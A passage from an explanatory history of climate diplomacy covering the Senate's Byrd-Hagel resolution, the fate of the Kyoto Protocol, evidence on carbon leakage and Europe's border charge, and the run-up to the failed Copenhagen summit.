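These numbers do not agree well. Hagel also put into the record a newspaper article by Jack Kemp, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 1996, which attributes to Charles River Associates a forecast of 250,000 lost jobs and a GDP 3.3% smaller. An economy 3.3% smaller than it would have been has lost much less than one that grows 3% less every year. Byrd, who found the Argonne study worrying, pointed out that he was describing its worst case. The speakers rarely said whether an estimate allowed for emissions trading, which could have lowered the cost. Those who cited the losses did not compare them with the damage that warming might do.

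The administration had no figures of its own to offer in response. It had promised an economic analysis for more than a year. According to Hagel, Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told a House committee about a week before the vote that the effort had failed. A few senators offered evidence that the costs might be lower. Baucus said that trading in sulphur dioxide permits had reduced acid rain pollution at less than a tenth of the cost industry had predicted, and Ron Wyden of Oregon said that his state had put mandatory limits on carbon dioxide and was still prospering.

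The estimates describe different kinds of harm. Argonne National Laboratory studied what would happen if six energy-hungry American industries faced limits and their competitors in developing countries did not. It concluded that the main effect would be to move output, jobs and emissions abroad. A binding limit for China could have prevented part of that harm. But Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, was concerned about the price of diesel and electricity in his state. Citing Yellen's testimony, he said that a return to 1990 emissions levels would require a tax of $100 per ton of carbon, which Kansas farmers would have had to pay whatever China did.

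Senators worried about competition from the European Union as well as China. John Chafee of Rhode Island, a Republican who wanted a treaty, noted that the United States exported $128 billion of goods to the EU in a year, more than ten times what it sold to China. The EU was offering to accept binding limits, but Chafee and Kerry feared that it would still gain an advantage by pooling its members' targets, so that Portugal could raise its emissions by 40% while other members cut theirs.

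### Signing without ratifying

Clinton called only for "meaningful participation" by developing countries, without the schedule or compliance period that the Senate demanded, but he did not get even that. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation in Kyoto, called that failure perhaps the "single disappointment and regret" of the talks (The Planning Report, 1997). He described the Clean Development Mechanism as a "down payment" on developing countries' participation.

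In a January 1998 speech (Congressional Record, 1998), Byrd praised the negotiators for securing emissions trading but said that the protocol had "virtually no chance" of winning two thirds of the Senate. He thought it plainly failed the resolution's first condition, that developing countries also commit to limits. He was less definite about the second, that the agreement not seriously harm the American economy, because the administration had still not shown what the protocol would cost. The American target of 7% below 1990 levels meant emissions more than 30% below where they would otherwise have been. Byrd asked Clinton not to sign yet, since developing countries might become more stubborn if they concluded that the president had only "talked tough."

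The administration tried to persuade developing countries one at a time. According to Hovi and colleagues, it met with several governments, including China's, and promoted voluntary "indexed" targets, which allow more emissions as an economy grows. In November 1998, at the climate conference in Buenos Aires, Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced that his country would voluntarily accept a binding target. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol within 24 hours of the announcement.

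Over the next year, Argentine officials worked with American advisers on a target linked to emissions per unit of GDP. If such a target required a 10% fall in emissions per dollar of output and the economy grew by 30%, total emissions could rise by 17%. Byrd's speeches suggest that he might have accepted something like this from a developing country. But he had named China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Korea as well as Argentina, and the larger emitters did not follow Menem.

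Signing did not make the United States a party. A statement reproduced in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *U.S. and Kyoto* argued that signing kept the country influential in talks on trading rules and put "no binding obligations" on American companies. The administration would seek ratification only after developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. Clinton left office in January 2001 without sending the protocol to the Senate.

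Hovi and colleagues asked 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three explanations for why the American delegation had agreed to a protocol that the Senate had rejected in advance. The first was that other countries thought the Senate was bluffing, and that the administration thought it could still meet the Senate's demands through later deals. The second was that the Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. The third was that Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, had given up on ratification and wanted an agreement that made them look good on climate.

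The second explanation got the least support. Several people pointed out that the Europeans had made large concessions to keep the Americans in. The third got the most support and the harshest criticism. Its supporters said the delegation had held out for keeping emissions at 1990 levels until Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible, and that the administration had no strategy for winning senators over. Others replied that Clinton and Gore both cared about the issue and that the White House had kept looking for terms the Senate could accept. One American interviewee said "we knew" the treaty would be "shredded" if the administration sent it to the Senate without commitments from key developing countries.

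The interviewees were recalling events from about ten years earlier, and none of them came from a developing country. The interviews are also better evidence about the negotiators than about the Senate. All three explanations assume that the Senate would have refused Kyoto, so support for any one of them does not show which of the two conditions mattered more.

A German interviewee said that the Americans used the resolution as a bargaining tool to push for flexibility on emissions trading and on counting the carbon that forests absorb. Another said that they also used it to try to bring developing countries on board, which other delegations considered wishful thinking. The Europeans badly wanted American participation and were willing to make concessions to get it. The G-77 would have had to accept limits on its own members, and it refused.

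### Bush's letter

On 13 March 2001, less than two months after taking office, Bush answered a letter from four Republican senators who had all sponsored the resolution. In his reply, *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (Bush, 2001), he opposed the protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These reasons match the resolution's two conditions. Bush added that the Senate's vote of 95 to 0 showed "a clear consensus" that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective.

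The vote does not quite support that claim. Senators voted more than four months before the protocol existed, and several who voted yes wanted a binding treaty. Still, Kyoto set no new limits for developing countries, so it clearly failed the resolution's first condition, as even Byrd had said.

Much of the letter is about American power plants. Hovi and colleagues note that during the 2000 campaign Bush had promised legislation to control four pollutants from these plants, including carbon dioxide. In the letter he refused to limit carbon dioxide, citing a Department of Energy study which found that limits would push utilities from coal to gas and make electricity much more expensive. He also mentioned energy shortages in California, incomplete science and the lack of commercial technology for capturing carbon. He did not mention China in this part of the letter. If Bush had only been waiting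 for other countries to act, he might have refused the treaty but kept his promise at home, though he could also have worried that a domestic limit would put American industry at a disadvantage.

On 28 March, Bush announced that the United States would not implement the protocol. He again cited the exemption for most of the world, costs to workers and doubts about the science, according to *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001), a defence of the decision from the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises the US Congress, reports that in June he proposed voluntary action, more research and better technology instead.

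The resolution's sponsors drew opposite conclusions from their own text. In the Congressional Record for May 2001, Hagel used it to argue that the protocol could not work. A few weeks later, Byrd said in the Congressional Record (2001) that he had wanted to shape the negotiations, not kill them. In August, after 178 countries had agreed in Bonn on how to carry out the protocol, Byrd (2001) said in *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response* that he was disappointed the United States had stayed "on the sidelines". Kerry wrote an amendment calling for a revised Kyoto Protocol or another binding agreement. According to the Office of Senator Kerry, it stated that the 1997 resolution should not lead the country to abandon its share of responsibility for the problem. The International Information Programs, a US government news service, reported that a Senate committee adopted his section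 on returning to the talks by 19 votes to 0. That section, like the resolution, had no legal force.

### Would a promise from China have been enough?

A Chinese commitment would probably have changed many votes. Byrd was a senior Democrat from a coal state, and he had said publicly what he would accept from China. Lieberman, Baucus, Chafee and others said outright that they wanted binding limits and that the absence of developing countries was the main flaw or one of the main ones. Officials in the Clinton administration also believed such commitments would change votes. One American told Hovi and colleagues that they had hoped to sway the Senate by persuading the country's major trading partners in the developing world to take part. Their two years of diplomacy suggests they thought those commitments mattered. A Chinese limit would also have made the forecasts of factories moving to China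 much less convincing.

Kyoto would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats. Even if every Democrat had voted for the treaty, 22 Republicans would have had to join them. Thirteen Republicans spoke or submitted statements before the Byrd-Hagel vote in July 1997, and only Chafee said that legally binding measures were necessary. Most of the others questioned the science, and several predicted ruinous energy prices. Inhofe had already promised to vote against the treaty. Another 33 senators, from either party, would have been enough to defeat it with him. Ford, a Democrat, was worried about Kentucky's coal miners, who would have lost work if American power stations burned less coal, whether or not Chinese ones did the same.

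The economic-harm condition would have given such senators a respectable reason to refuse. The resolution does not define "serious harm", so each could have decided what counted. In 1998 Byrd was still waiting for the figures. A favorable analysis that assumed cheap emissions trading might have reassured him, but it would hardly have reassured Hagel, who opposed trading altogether. In the example of countries A and B, these senators thought that A would lose by cutting emissions even if B cut them too, so the obstacle lay at home.

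A Chinese commitment was therefore probably necessary for ratification, but probably not sufficient. Nobody can be sure, because China never offered one and no president asked the Senate to vote on the protocol. A cheap enough treaty that included China might have split the Republicans, especially if companies that hoped to profit from emissions trading had lobbied for it. The opponents' complaints about cost, like those about China, could also have been partly tactical.

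In *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary* (2007), the Competitive Enterprise Institute celebrated the Senate's "foresight and prudence". The institute is a free-market group that opposes limits on emissions for reasons that go well beyond China. In another article, *Kyoto Anniversary*, it argued that Clinton and Bush had made the same decision by keeping the protocol from the Senate, and it criticised Bush for not basing his case squarely on the resolution. Bush's March 2001 letter did present the resolution as one argument among several.

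The words "or thereafter" also let opponents apply the two conditions to any later agreement under the Climate Convention. American negotiators had to allow for this when they settled the legal form of the 2015 Paris Agreement. China made a pledge under that agreement, but many Republicans still opposed it, complaining of its cost and of how little China had promised. Their opposition is only weak evidence of what would have happened if China had accepted limits in 1997, because China chose its own target for Paris and that target was not legally binding, as Byrd had wanted it to be.

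## What happened to the countries that accepted limits first?

When President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, it did not yet bind any country. Its remaining supporters needed almost four more years, and Russia's help, to bring it into force. All 36 countries that stayed in until the end of 2012 met their targets. As a group they cut emissions by far more than they had promised, but most of the additional cuts came from the collapse of the Soviet economy two decades earlier. Canada withdrew just before the end, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the next period. American senators had expected factories to move abroad. Economists have found that some carbon-heavy production did move, but they have found little sign of serious harm to the firms under limits. This was a mild test, however, because those firms got most of their pollution permits free.

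### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (text in the UN Treaty Collection) could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including Annex I countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A rich country could therefore ratify knowing that its limit would not take effect until most other rich emitters had joined. The threshold gave it no such protection against China, whose emissions did not count towards the 55%.

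Delegates in Kyoto argued over what share of industrialized countries' emissions the ratifying countries had to account for before the protocol could take effect. Estrada, who chaired the talks, proposed 60%. The chair of the drafting group suggested 75%, and Estrada replied that the text should then carry a footnote saying that this gave one party a veto, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The G-77 would not accept anything above 50%. The official shares show that Estrada meant the United States, the only party with more than a quarter of those emissions.

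| | Share of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions, 1990 |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| All others | 8.4% |

Without the United States, the other countries accounted for at most 63.9% of the emissions counted toward the threshold, so the United States could have blocked the treaty alone under a 75% threshold but not under the 55% one. Australia also refused to ratify, which left 61.8%. The treaty then needed both Russia and Japan, because the total would have fallen to 44.4% without Russia or 53.3% without Japan. Even with the G-77's 50% threshold, it would have needed Russia, though not Japan.

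Japan and Russia both won favorable terms. In Bonn in July 2001, Japan secured generous credit for the carbon its forests absorb, and it ratified the Kyoto Protocol the following year. In Marrakesh that November, the other parties raised Russia's annual forest allowance from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon, but Russia still waited another three years to ratify.

Russia also wanted help with trade. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, after settling for a smaller rise in Russian domestic gas prices than it had sought. President Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this would help speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Neither side published a written bargain linking the two, but Putin's remark makes some link very likely. Russia handed its ratification to the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, in Nairobi that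 November, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The protocol took effect ninety days later, on 16 February 2005. It then had 128 parties, and 30 industrialised countries had binding targets, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005*.

Russia did not need to cut its emissions, which were about a third below its target, and it could sell the difference. But Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, note that negotiators in 1997 had expected the United States to be a large buyer, so Bush's decision made Russia's surplus worth much less. That probably helps explain why Russia looked elsewhere for a reward. The threshold, which was meant to keep rich countries from having to act alone, let Russia demand something in return for joining even though it had no cuts to make.

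The EU passed the law for its own carbon market in 2003, without waiting to see whether Russia would ratify Kyoto. The market opened in January 2005, a few weeks before the treaty became binding.

### Who met the targets, and how

The first period ran from 2008 to 2012, and the final figures came out at the end of 2015. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that 27 of the 36 countries kept their emissions within their limits. The other nine were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1% of the emissions the protocol allowed in an average year, and they covered it with allowances and credits from abroad.

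Japan, for example, had to buy credits to meet its target. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by its government's accounts they averaged 1.4% above it. Counting forests lowered that figure by 3.9 percentage points and the purchased credits lowered it by another 5.9, so Japan finished at 8.4% below.

The accounting rules also helped some countries that did not need to buy anything. Morel and Shishlov calculate that Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia met their targets only because they could count changes in forests and land use. Australia, which did not ratify until 2007, gained the most. Its target already allowed an 8% rise in emissions, and because its land had been a net source of carbon in 1990, another rule gave it extra allowances worth 31.6% of its base-year emissions.

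Together, the 36 countries had promised to cut emissions by 4%, and they cut them by 24%, beating their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Most of this was "hot air", the fall in emissions in former communist countries that had already happened when governments signed the protocol, which came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Without the hot air and the 0.4 billion tonnes from forest and land-use rules, the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes. Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, at 0.3 billion tonnes a year, would have covered that.

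Kyoto was not very demanding, even for the countries that took it seriously. According to Morel and Shishlov, a target that cancelled out the hot air would have required a 22.5% cut instead of 4%. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the rich countries would have had to find another 1.2 billion tonnes of reductions a year. That treaty would have been much harder to meet, and nobody has tested whether governments would have complied.

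Some of the credits also did little to reduce emissions. Russia and Ukraine could earn credits by, for instance, putting out fires in coal waste, and then sell them to European companies. The Stockholm Environment Institute took a random sample of 60 projects and judged that 73% of the offsets did not represent additional cuts (BBC News, *Carbon credits undercut climate change actions*, 2015). Each credit used up one of the seller's own allowances, which should have prevented the trade from raising total emissions. But Russia and Ukraine had far more allowances than they could use, so they could give some up without cutting their own emissions, while the buyer could emit more.

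The targets may still have reduced emissions. Two studies estimated what emissions would have been without them and reached different results. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, based the estimate on the emissions of countries without targets and found that the protocol had lowered emissions by about 7% in the countries that ratified. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used a related method on the major emitters and found very little evidence of a reduction. These results may be compatible, because Maamoun estimated a joint effect for the whole group, and a 7% effect can be detectable in a group but too small to tell from chance in any one country. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimated that the EU's carbon market alone cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between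 2008 and 2016. For comparison, the financial crisis cut developed countries' annual emissions by 1.5 billion tonnes in two years.

### Canada, Japan and Russia

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. The Liberal government that ratified the protocol in 2002 did little to meet the target, and the Conservatives, who took office in 2006, said Canada could not meet it.

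The protocol let any party give a year's notice of withdrawal once it had been bound for three years. Peter Kent, Canada's environment minister, announced his country's withdrawal in December 2011, and it took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the period ended. Kent said that Kyoto could not work without the United States and China, and that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign credits. The official penalty for missing a target was to lose 1.3 tonnes of allowances in the next period for every tonne of excess, which did not threaten a country that did not intend to have a target in that period.

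Kent's complaint about the United States was reasonable, since Canadian firms compete with American ones more than with anyone else. But it had been just as true in 2002, when Canada ratified more than a year after Bush had pulled out. By 2011, a different party was in power, Alberta was producing more oil, and the cost of compliance had grown. Canada is also poor evidence of how accepting limits first affects an economy, because it hardly tried to keep its promise.

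Japan can more plausibly say that its rivals' lack of targets put it off. It met its own target, at some expense, while China and the United States had none to meet. At the Cancún climate conference in December 2010, its delegates said that Japan would not accept a second target under the protocol in any circumstances, and called for one treaty covering all the big emitters. Their complaint about coverage was correct, since the countries with binding targets produced 24% of the world's emissions in 2010, by Morel and Shishlov's figures. The nuclear accident at Fukushima a few months later gave Japan a domestic reason too, because it had to burn more fossil fuel to replace the power from its reactors.

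Russia gave much the same reason for refusing, though it had made no comparable sacrifice. Countries had about 13 billion unused permits left by 2012, and Russia held almost 7 billion of them, according to *Bursting Kyoto’s Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)* (2012) by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. That year's conference in Doha let countries use their own surplus in the second period if they accepted a new target. Russia had no target and so no use for its permits, but the loss was largely nominal because few governments wanted to buy them anyway.

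The second period ran from 2013 to 2020. The EU, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and a few others accepted targets, but together they produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. New Zealand, which had proposed double conditionality in 1997, did not join them. The amendment that created the second period came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. By then the EU had been cutting emissions for years under its own laws. Going first had not persuaded China or India to accept binding limits, and the first group had not stayed together.

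### Did industry move abroad?

Morel and Shishlov compare industry in 1990 and 2010. Industrial output grew by 2.9% in the countries with targets, excluding the former communist ones, and by 20.3% in the United States and Canada. Emissions per unit of output fell by about the same amount in both groups, 22.8% and 21.4%. The gap in growth is consistent with the senators' worry about jobs, but it doesn't show that the targets slowed growth. Half of those twenty years came before anyone had ratified a target, and the groups differed in many other ways, including Japan's long slump.

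Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, calculated the carbon content of trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. Carbon content is all the carbon dioxide emitted in making an imported good, including emissions from the electricity and materials used. They then examined how trade changed when one country in a pair ratified a binding target and the other did not. To separate Kyoto's effect from other influences, they controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year.

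They found that a country with a target imported about 8% more carbon from a country without one than it otherwise would have. The imports also contained about 3% more carbon relative to their value. The effect appeared in eight of the 12 industries, ranging from 8% to 24%, and was largest in carbon-heavy ones such as metals and paper. Handling changes over time differently gave only 2%, and leaving out China and the former communist countries gave 3%.

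This is evidence of leakage, but the 8% is easy to overinterpret. When Aichele and Felbermayr estimated imports and exports separately, a country's own target had no clear effect on the carbon it imported. The effect on exports was stronger. Countries with targets exported less, and their exports became cleaner. Only the drop in exports fits the fear about competitiveness.

A leakage rate compares the rise in emissions abroad with the cut at home, so the 8% figure is not a leakage rate. Suppose a country's limits cause it to import an extra 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in goods. Leakage is 10% if the country cut its own emissions by 80 million tonnes, but 50% if it cut them by 16 million. Aichele and Felbermayr had no reliable figure for the cut at home, so they could not tell which rate was closer to the truth. Earlier computer models had mostly predicted leakage of between 5% and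 40%, though one predicted as much as 130%.

Felbermayr (2018) reported a less encouraging result for whole countries. Kyoto had reduced emissions within their borders but had not affected their carbon footprints, which include emissions from producing their imports. This comparison also stops in 2007, a year before the targets took effect, so it can only show how countries behaved while preparing for them.

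Research on individual firms is more encouraging. Europe's carbon market caps emissions from more than 12,000 power stations and factories, which must hand in a permit for every tonne they emit and can trade permits with one another. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) used a quirk in the market's rules, which require a plant that burns fuel to take part if its capacity is at least 20 megawatts. If two firms each have 30 megawatts in total, one with plants of 25 and 5 is in the market, while one with two plants of 15 is not.

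A study of the EU carbon market matched 149 regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones in the same industries and followed them from 1996 to 2012. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% relative to the others in the market's first phase (2005 to 2007) and by 16% in the second (2008 to 2012), with no measurable fall in output or employment. They invested in cleaner equipment and did not import more inputs, or dirtier ones, as they would have if they had been outsourcing the polluting part of their work.

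The matching was imperfect, because at the start the regulated firms still typically emitted more than twice as much as the firms they were matched with. France may also be a favourable case, since Colmer and colleagues cite studies that found a cut in emissions in Norway but none in Germany or Lithuania. Findings on the economic effects are more consistent, and most studies have found no harm to the regulated firms.

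Multinational companies should find it easiest to move production, since they already have plants elsewhere. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, examined the regional emissions of 1,122 such companies, including 261 under the European carbon market, and found no sign that the market had pushed emissions out of Europe, even within energy-intensive companies. They concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage, which leaves open the effect of larger ones. The price of a European permit rose above €30 in the early years, fell almost to zero in 2007, and was mostly between €8 and €15 after the financial crisis.

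Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, did find leakage within multinationals. They located almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 companies and used maps of emissions to estimate how emissions changed around each site from 2010 to 2019. When France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around French-owned sites rose about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones. Across Europe, companies more exposed to carbon prices invested less at home but no less worldwide. The estimates are rough because the maps cannot separate a subsidiary's emissions from its neighbours'. But Dechezleprêtre and colleagues relied on emissions that companies reported themselves, by region rather than by country, so they could easily have missed a small shift to Africa.

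### Why the studies disagree

Trade data can capture shifts in production that firm data miss. Suppose a French car maker stops buying steel from a French mill and buys it from a Chinese one. Trade figures include the switch regardless of who made it. A study that looks only for emissions moving to the steel company's own foreign plants would miss it, because another company owns the Chinese mill. Colmer and colleagues might detect it as lost output at the French mill, but not if unregulated French mills lost orders for the same reason.

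Trade studies have to estimate the carbon in each shipment from industry averages, and Kyoto's effects are hard to separate from whatever else changed in each country. Firm studies compare similar companies in the same national economy, so they better isolate the effect of the carbon price. Neither kind measures leakage through the world price of fuel.

Free permits make all the European results harder to interpret. During the period Colmer and colleagues studied, governments generally gave permits to manufacturers instead of selling them. Suppose a steel mill emits 100 tonnes, receives 90 free permits, and can buy or sell permits at €20. Cutting a tonne saves or earns it €20, the same as if it had bought all its permits. But its total bill is €200 instead of €2,000, and it could lose the free permits if it closed and moved abroad. The mill therefore still has a reason to cut emissions, but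 much less reason to leave.

Colmer and colleagues leave the allocation of permits out of their main analysis, partly because they had no convincing way to isolate its effect. Their results show that European factories could cut emissions without obvious harm when governments protected them from most of the cost. We can't infer from this what would happen at €80 a tonne with no free permits, which is where the EU is now heading.

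### Europe's border charge

The EU is replacing the free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making the goods, at a price linked to the price of European permits. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The charge grows as European producers lose their free permits, which should be gone by 2034.

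Suppose that making a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and that a European mill would originally have received free permits for 1.5 tonnes. In 2026 the European mill still gets 97.5% of those permits, or about 1.46 tonnes' worth, so the importer pays for the remaining 0.54 tonnes, which costs €43. In 2034, with no free permits left, the importer would pay for both tonnes, or €160. If the foreign mill had already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the 2034 charge would be €140.

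From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge has applied to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but under changes the EU made in 2025, certificates don't go on sale until February 2027. In December 2026, importers owe money for a year's worth of goods and have not yet paid any.

China and India object strongly. In 2021 they joined Brazil and South Africa in calling such charges discriminatory and contrary to common but differentiated responsibilities. China, on behalf of all four, asked to put the subject on the agenda of the 2024 climate conference in Baku. The fairness objection is serious because Kyoto exempted developing countries from limits, but an Indian steel exporter will face the same carbon price as a German mill, and the EU will keep the money. The EU answers that it charges foreign producers no more than its own, and that without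 the charge it could not stop giving out free permits.

The deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and India has been setting up its own. Both had other reasons to do so, and it is too early to tell how much the European charge mattered.

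In the example of countries A and B, a charge of 3 for staying out was enough to make B cut its emissions once A did. The European charge is much narrower, because it applies only to certain goods entering the EU. A mill that sells only within China pays nothing, and a Chinese company that exports can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without changing how it makes either.

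## Why did the Copenhagen summit end without a treaty?

Kyoto's first targets were due to expire at the end of 2012, and governments had given themselves until December 2009 to agree on what should follow. About 115 presidents and prime ministers came to Copenhagen to complete that agreement, but a treaty was probably out of reach before the conference opened. President Obama could not promise binding cuts that Congress had not approved, and China and India did not want binding limits at all. The summit produced a three-page political statement, the Copenhagen Accord, which put no legal limit on anyone's emissions and which the conference did not adopt. British ministers blamed China, Chinese officials blamed the rich countries, and delegates from almost everywhere blamed the Danish hosts, who had run the conference badly.

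### What had changed since 1997

By 2009 China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, as McCarthy and Owen noted in the Independent on Sunday report *China stands accused of wrecking global deal*. That weakened the developing countries' case for having no limits, although the average person in China still emitted about a third as much as the average American.

In December 2007, at a conference in Bali, governments agreed to negotiate over what every country would do, which the Berlin Mandate had ruled out twelve years earlier. Their decision, UNFCCC's *Bali action plan* (2007), called on all parties to contribute in line with their capabilities. But developed countries were still to discuss commitments or actions, including numerical targets, while developing countries were to discuss only actions, supported by money and technology from developed countries.

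These talks ran alongside older ones, begun in 2005, on new Kyoto targets for the rich countries that had ratified the protocol. The EU and Japan risked accepting binding targets on the Kyoto track while the United States and China agreed to something much looser, or to nothing, on the other. Developing countries wanted the Kyoto targets settled regardless. The Kyoto track made little progress in 2009, according to IISD's *A Brief Analysis of the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009), a commentary from the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Developing countries repeatedly asked for numbers, but developed countries said they could not discuss them without the United States and the major developing countries.

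Governments also had not decided what kind of document they were writing. In the Bali decision, they called for an "agreed outcome", a phrase that reflected their lack of agreement on both its legal form and its ambition, according to Centre for Policy Research's *The Copenhagen Agreed Outcome* (2021). By June 2009, the draft on the wider track was nearly 200 pages long.

A few weeks before the summit, Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, suggested settling for a "politically binding" deal and turning it into law later. *Bad COP and Not Much “Hopenhagen”* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023), a Harvard teaching case, reports that this broke a promise Denmark had made to Brazil and others while lobbying to host the conference. But Rasmussen had some reason to doubt that a treaty was possible. In November the American government had conceded that Congress would not pass a climate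 law before the summit (Lee and Johnston, *The Copenhagen Challenge*, 2010).

### The offers on the table

Most of the large emitters did arrive with a figure for 2020.

| | Change by 2020 | Measured from | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −20%, or −30% | 1990 | For 30%, comparable cuts by other developed countries and adequate contributions from developing ones |
| United States | About −17% | 2005 | Passage of a climate law by Congress |
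| Japan | −25% | 1990 | A fair and effective agreement including all major economies, with ambitious targets |
| Australia | −5%, −15% or −25% | 2000 | For the higher figures, a global deal with commitments from other large emitters, and for 25% a very ambitious one |
| China | −40% to −45% per unit of GDP | 2005 | None |
| India | −20% to −25% per unit of GDP | 2005 | None |

The offers are hard to compare because they use different base years. American emissions had grown by about a sixth between 1990 and 2005, so a cut of 17% from the 2005 level would bring them to 3% or 4% below the 1990 level. In Kyoto, Clinton's delegation had accepted a cut to 7% below the 1990 level, to be reached about a decade sooner.

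China and India offered to limit carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of GDP, as Argentina had planned to do a decade earlier. Such a target allows emissions to grow with the economy. Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who advised the Maldives at the summit, wrote in the Taipei Times (2009) that China's economy doubled every decade. At that pace it would be about 2.8 times as large in 2020 as in 2005. If China emitted 100 units of carbon dioxide in 2005, a 45% cut in intensity would bring its 2020 emissions to 2.8 times 55, or about 155 units, and a 40% cut would bring them to about 170. Under the 45% target, emissions would have stayed level only if the economy had grown by no more than about 4% a year, and it was growing at more than twice that rate.

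China's premier, Wen Jiabao, said in his speech to the summit, *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation To Advance the Historical Process* (Wen, 2009), that China had already reduced its carbon intensity by 46% between 1990 and 2005. Its total emissions still more than doubled in those years. The new target asked for slightly less improvement over the next 15 years than China had achieved over the previous 15. Meeting it would still require work, because the cheapest savings tend to come first, and Wen said it would take "tremendous efforts". But China was promising only to continue at about the same pace, and the target allowed its total emissions to grow much larger.

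### The Danish draft

Rasmussen's government had tried to get around the 200 pages by writing its own compromise text and showing it to twenty or thirty selected countries shortly before the conference. On the second day The Guardian published a leaked version. Dannecker and colleagues quote a report in which Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who chaired the G-77, complained that the text tried "to treat rich and poor countries as equal". He said it would destroy both the Climate Convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

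The following Monday, the African countries and the least developed countries protested that ministers had been discussing only the wider track. They demanded a halt to nearly all talks except those on new Kyoto targets, and the rest of the G-77 supported them. Two days later the Danes announced that they would put forward two texts of their own after all, and so many countries objected that the conference lost a day. That same day, Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister chairing the conference, handed over the chair to Rasmussen.

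On Thursday morning, 17 December, Rasmussen gave up on the Danish texts. Small groups began working on the official ones, but at 3 a.m. the next day most groups reported little progress, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). One delegate told IISD that ministers could not negotiate from such complicated texts and that the leaders would have to start from scratch.

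### Who would check China's figures

American negotiators had meanwhile made outside checks on China's emissions one of their main demands because of the Senate. According to Lee and Johnston, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who wanted mandatory limits, said that without such checks opponents of a climate law could more easily argue that jobs would go abroad. Diplomats called the subject "MRV", for measurement, reporting and verification.

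Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, announced in Copenhagen that the United States would work with others to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries. She said it was hard to imagine the United States offering that much "in the absence of transparency" from China. So if China refused, poorer countries could blame it for the loss of the money. Jairam Ramesh, India's environment minister, later said that Obama had told the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives that they would get nothing unless Brazil, South Africa, India and China signed. Bangladesh's prime minister asked Ramesh whether India would deny her country the money.

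China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, complained about both parts of this demand, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi On Premier Wen Jiabao's Participation*. He argued that China's target was voluntary, so it should not need international verification, and that it should not be linked to money for other countries. The American request was reasonable in itself, because countries have little reason to act on a rival's promise if nobody can check it. But it would have been more persuasive if the United States had had a law behind its own target.

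### The night of 17 December

On Thursday evening, the leaders had dinner with Denmark's queen. According to Beijing Review (2010), a Chinese state magazine, a foreign leader mentioned to Wen that a small group would meet afterwards to discuss a new text. China was on that leader's list of invited countries, but nobody had told the Chinese delegation. Wen left for his hotel and sent a vice foreign minister, He Yafei, to complain to the hosts about "hidden motives".

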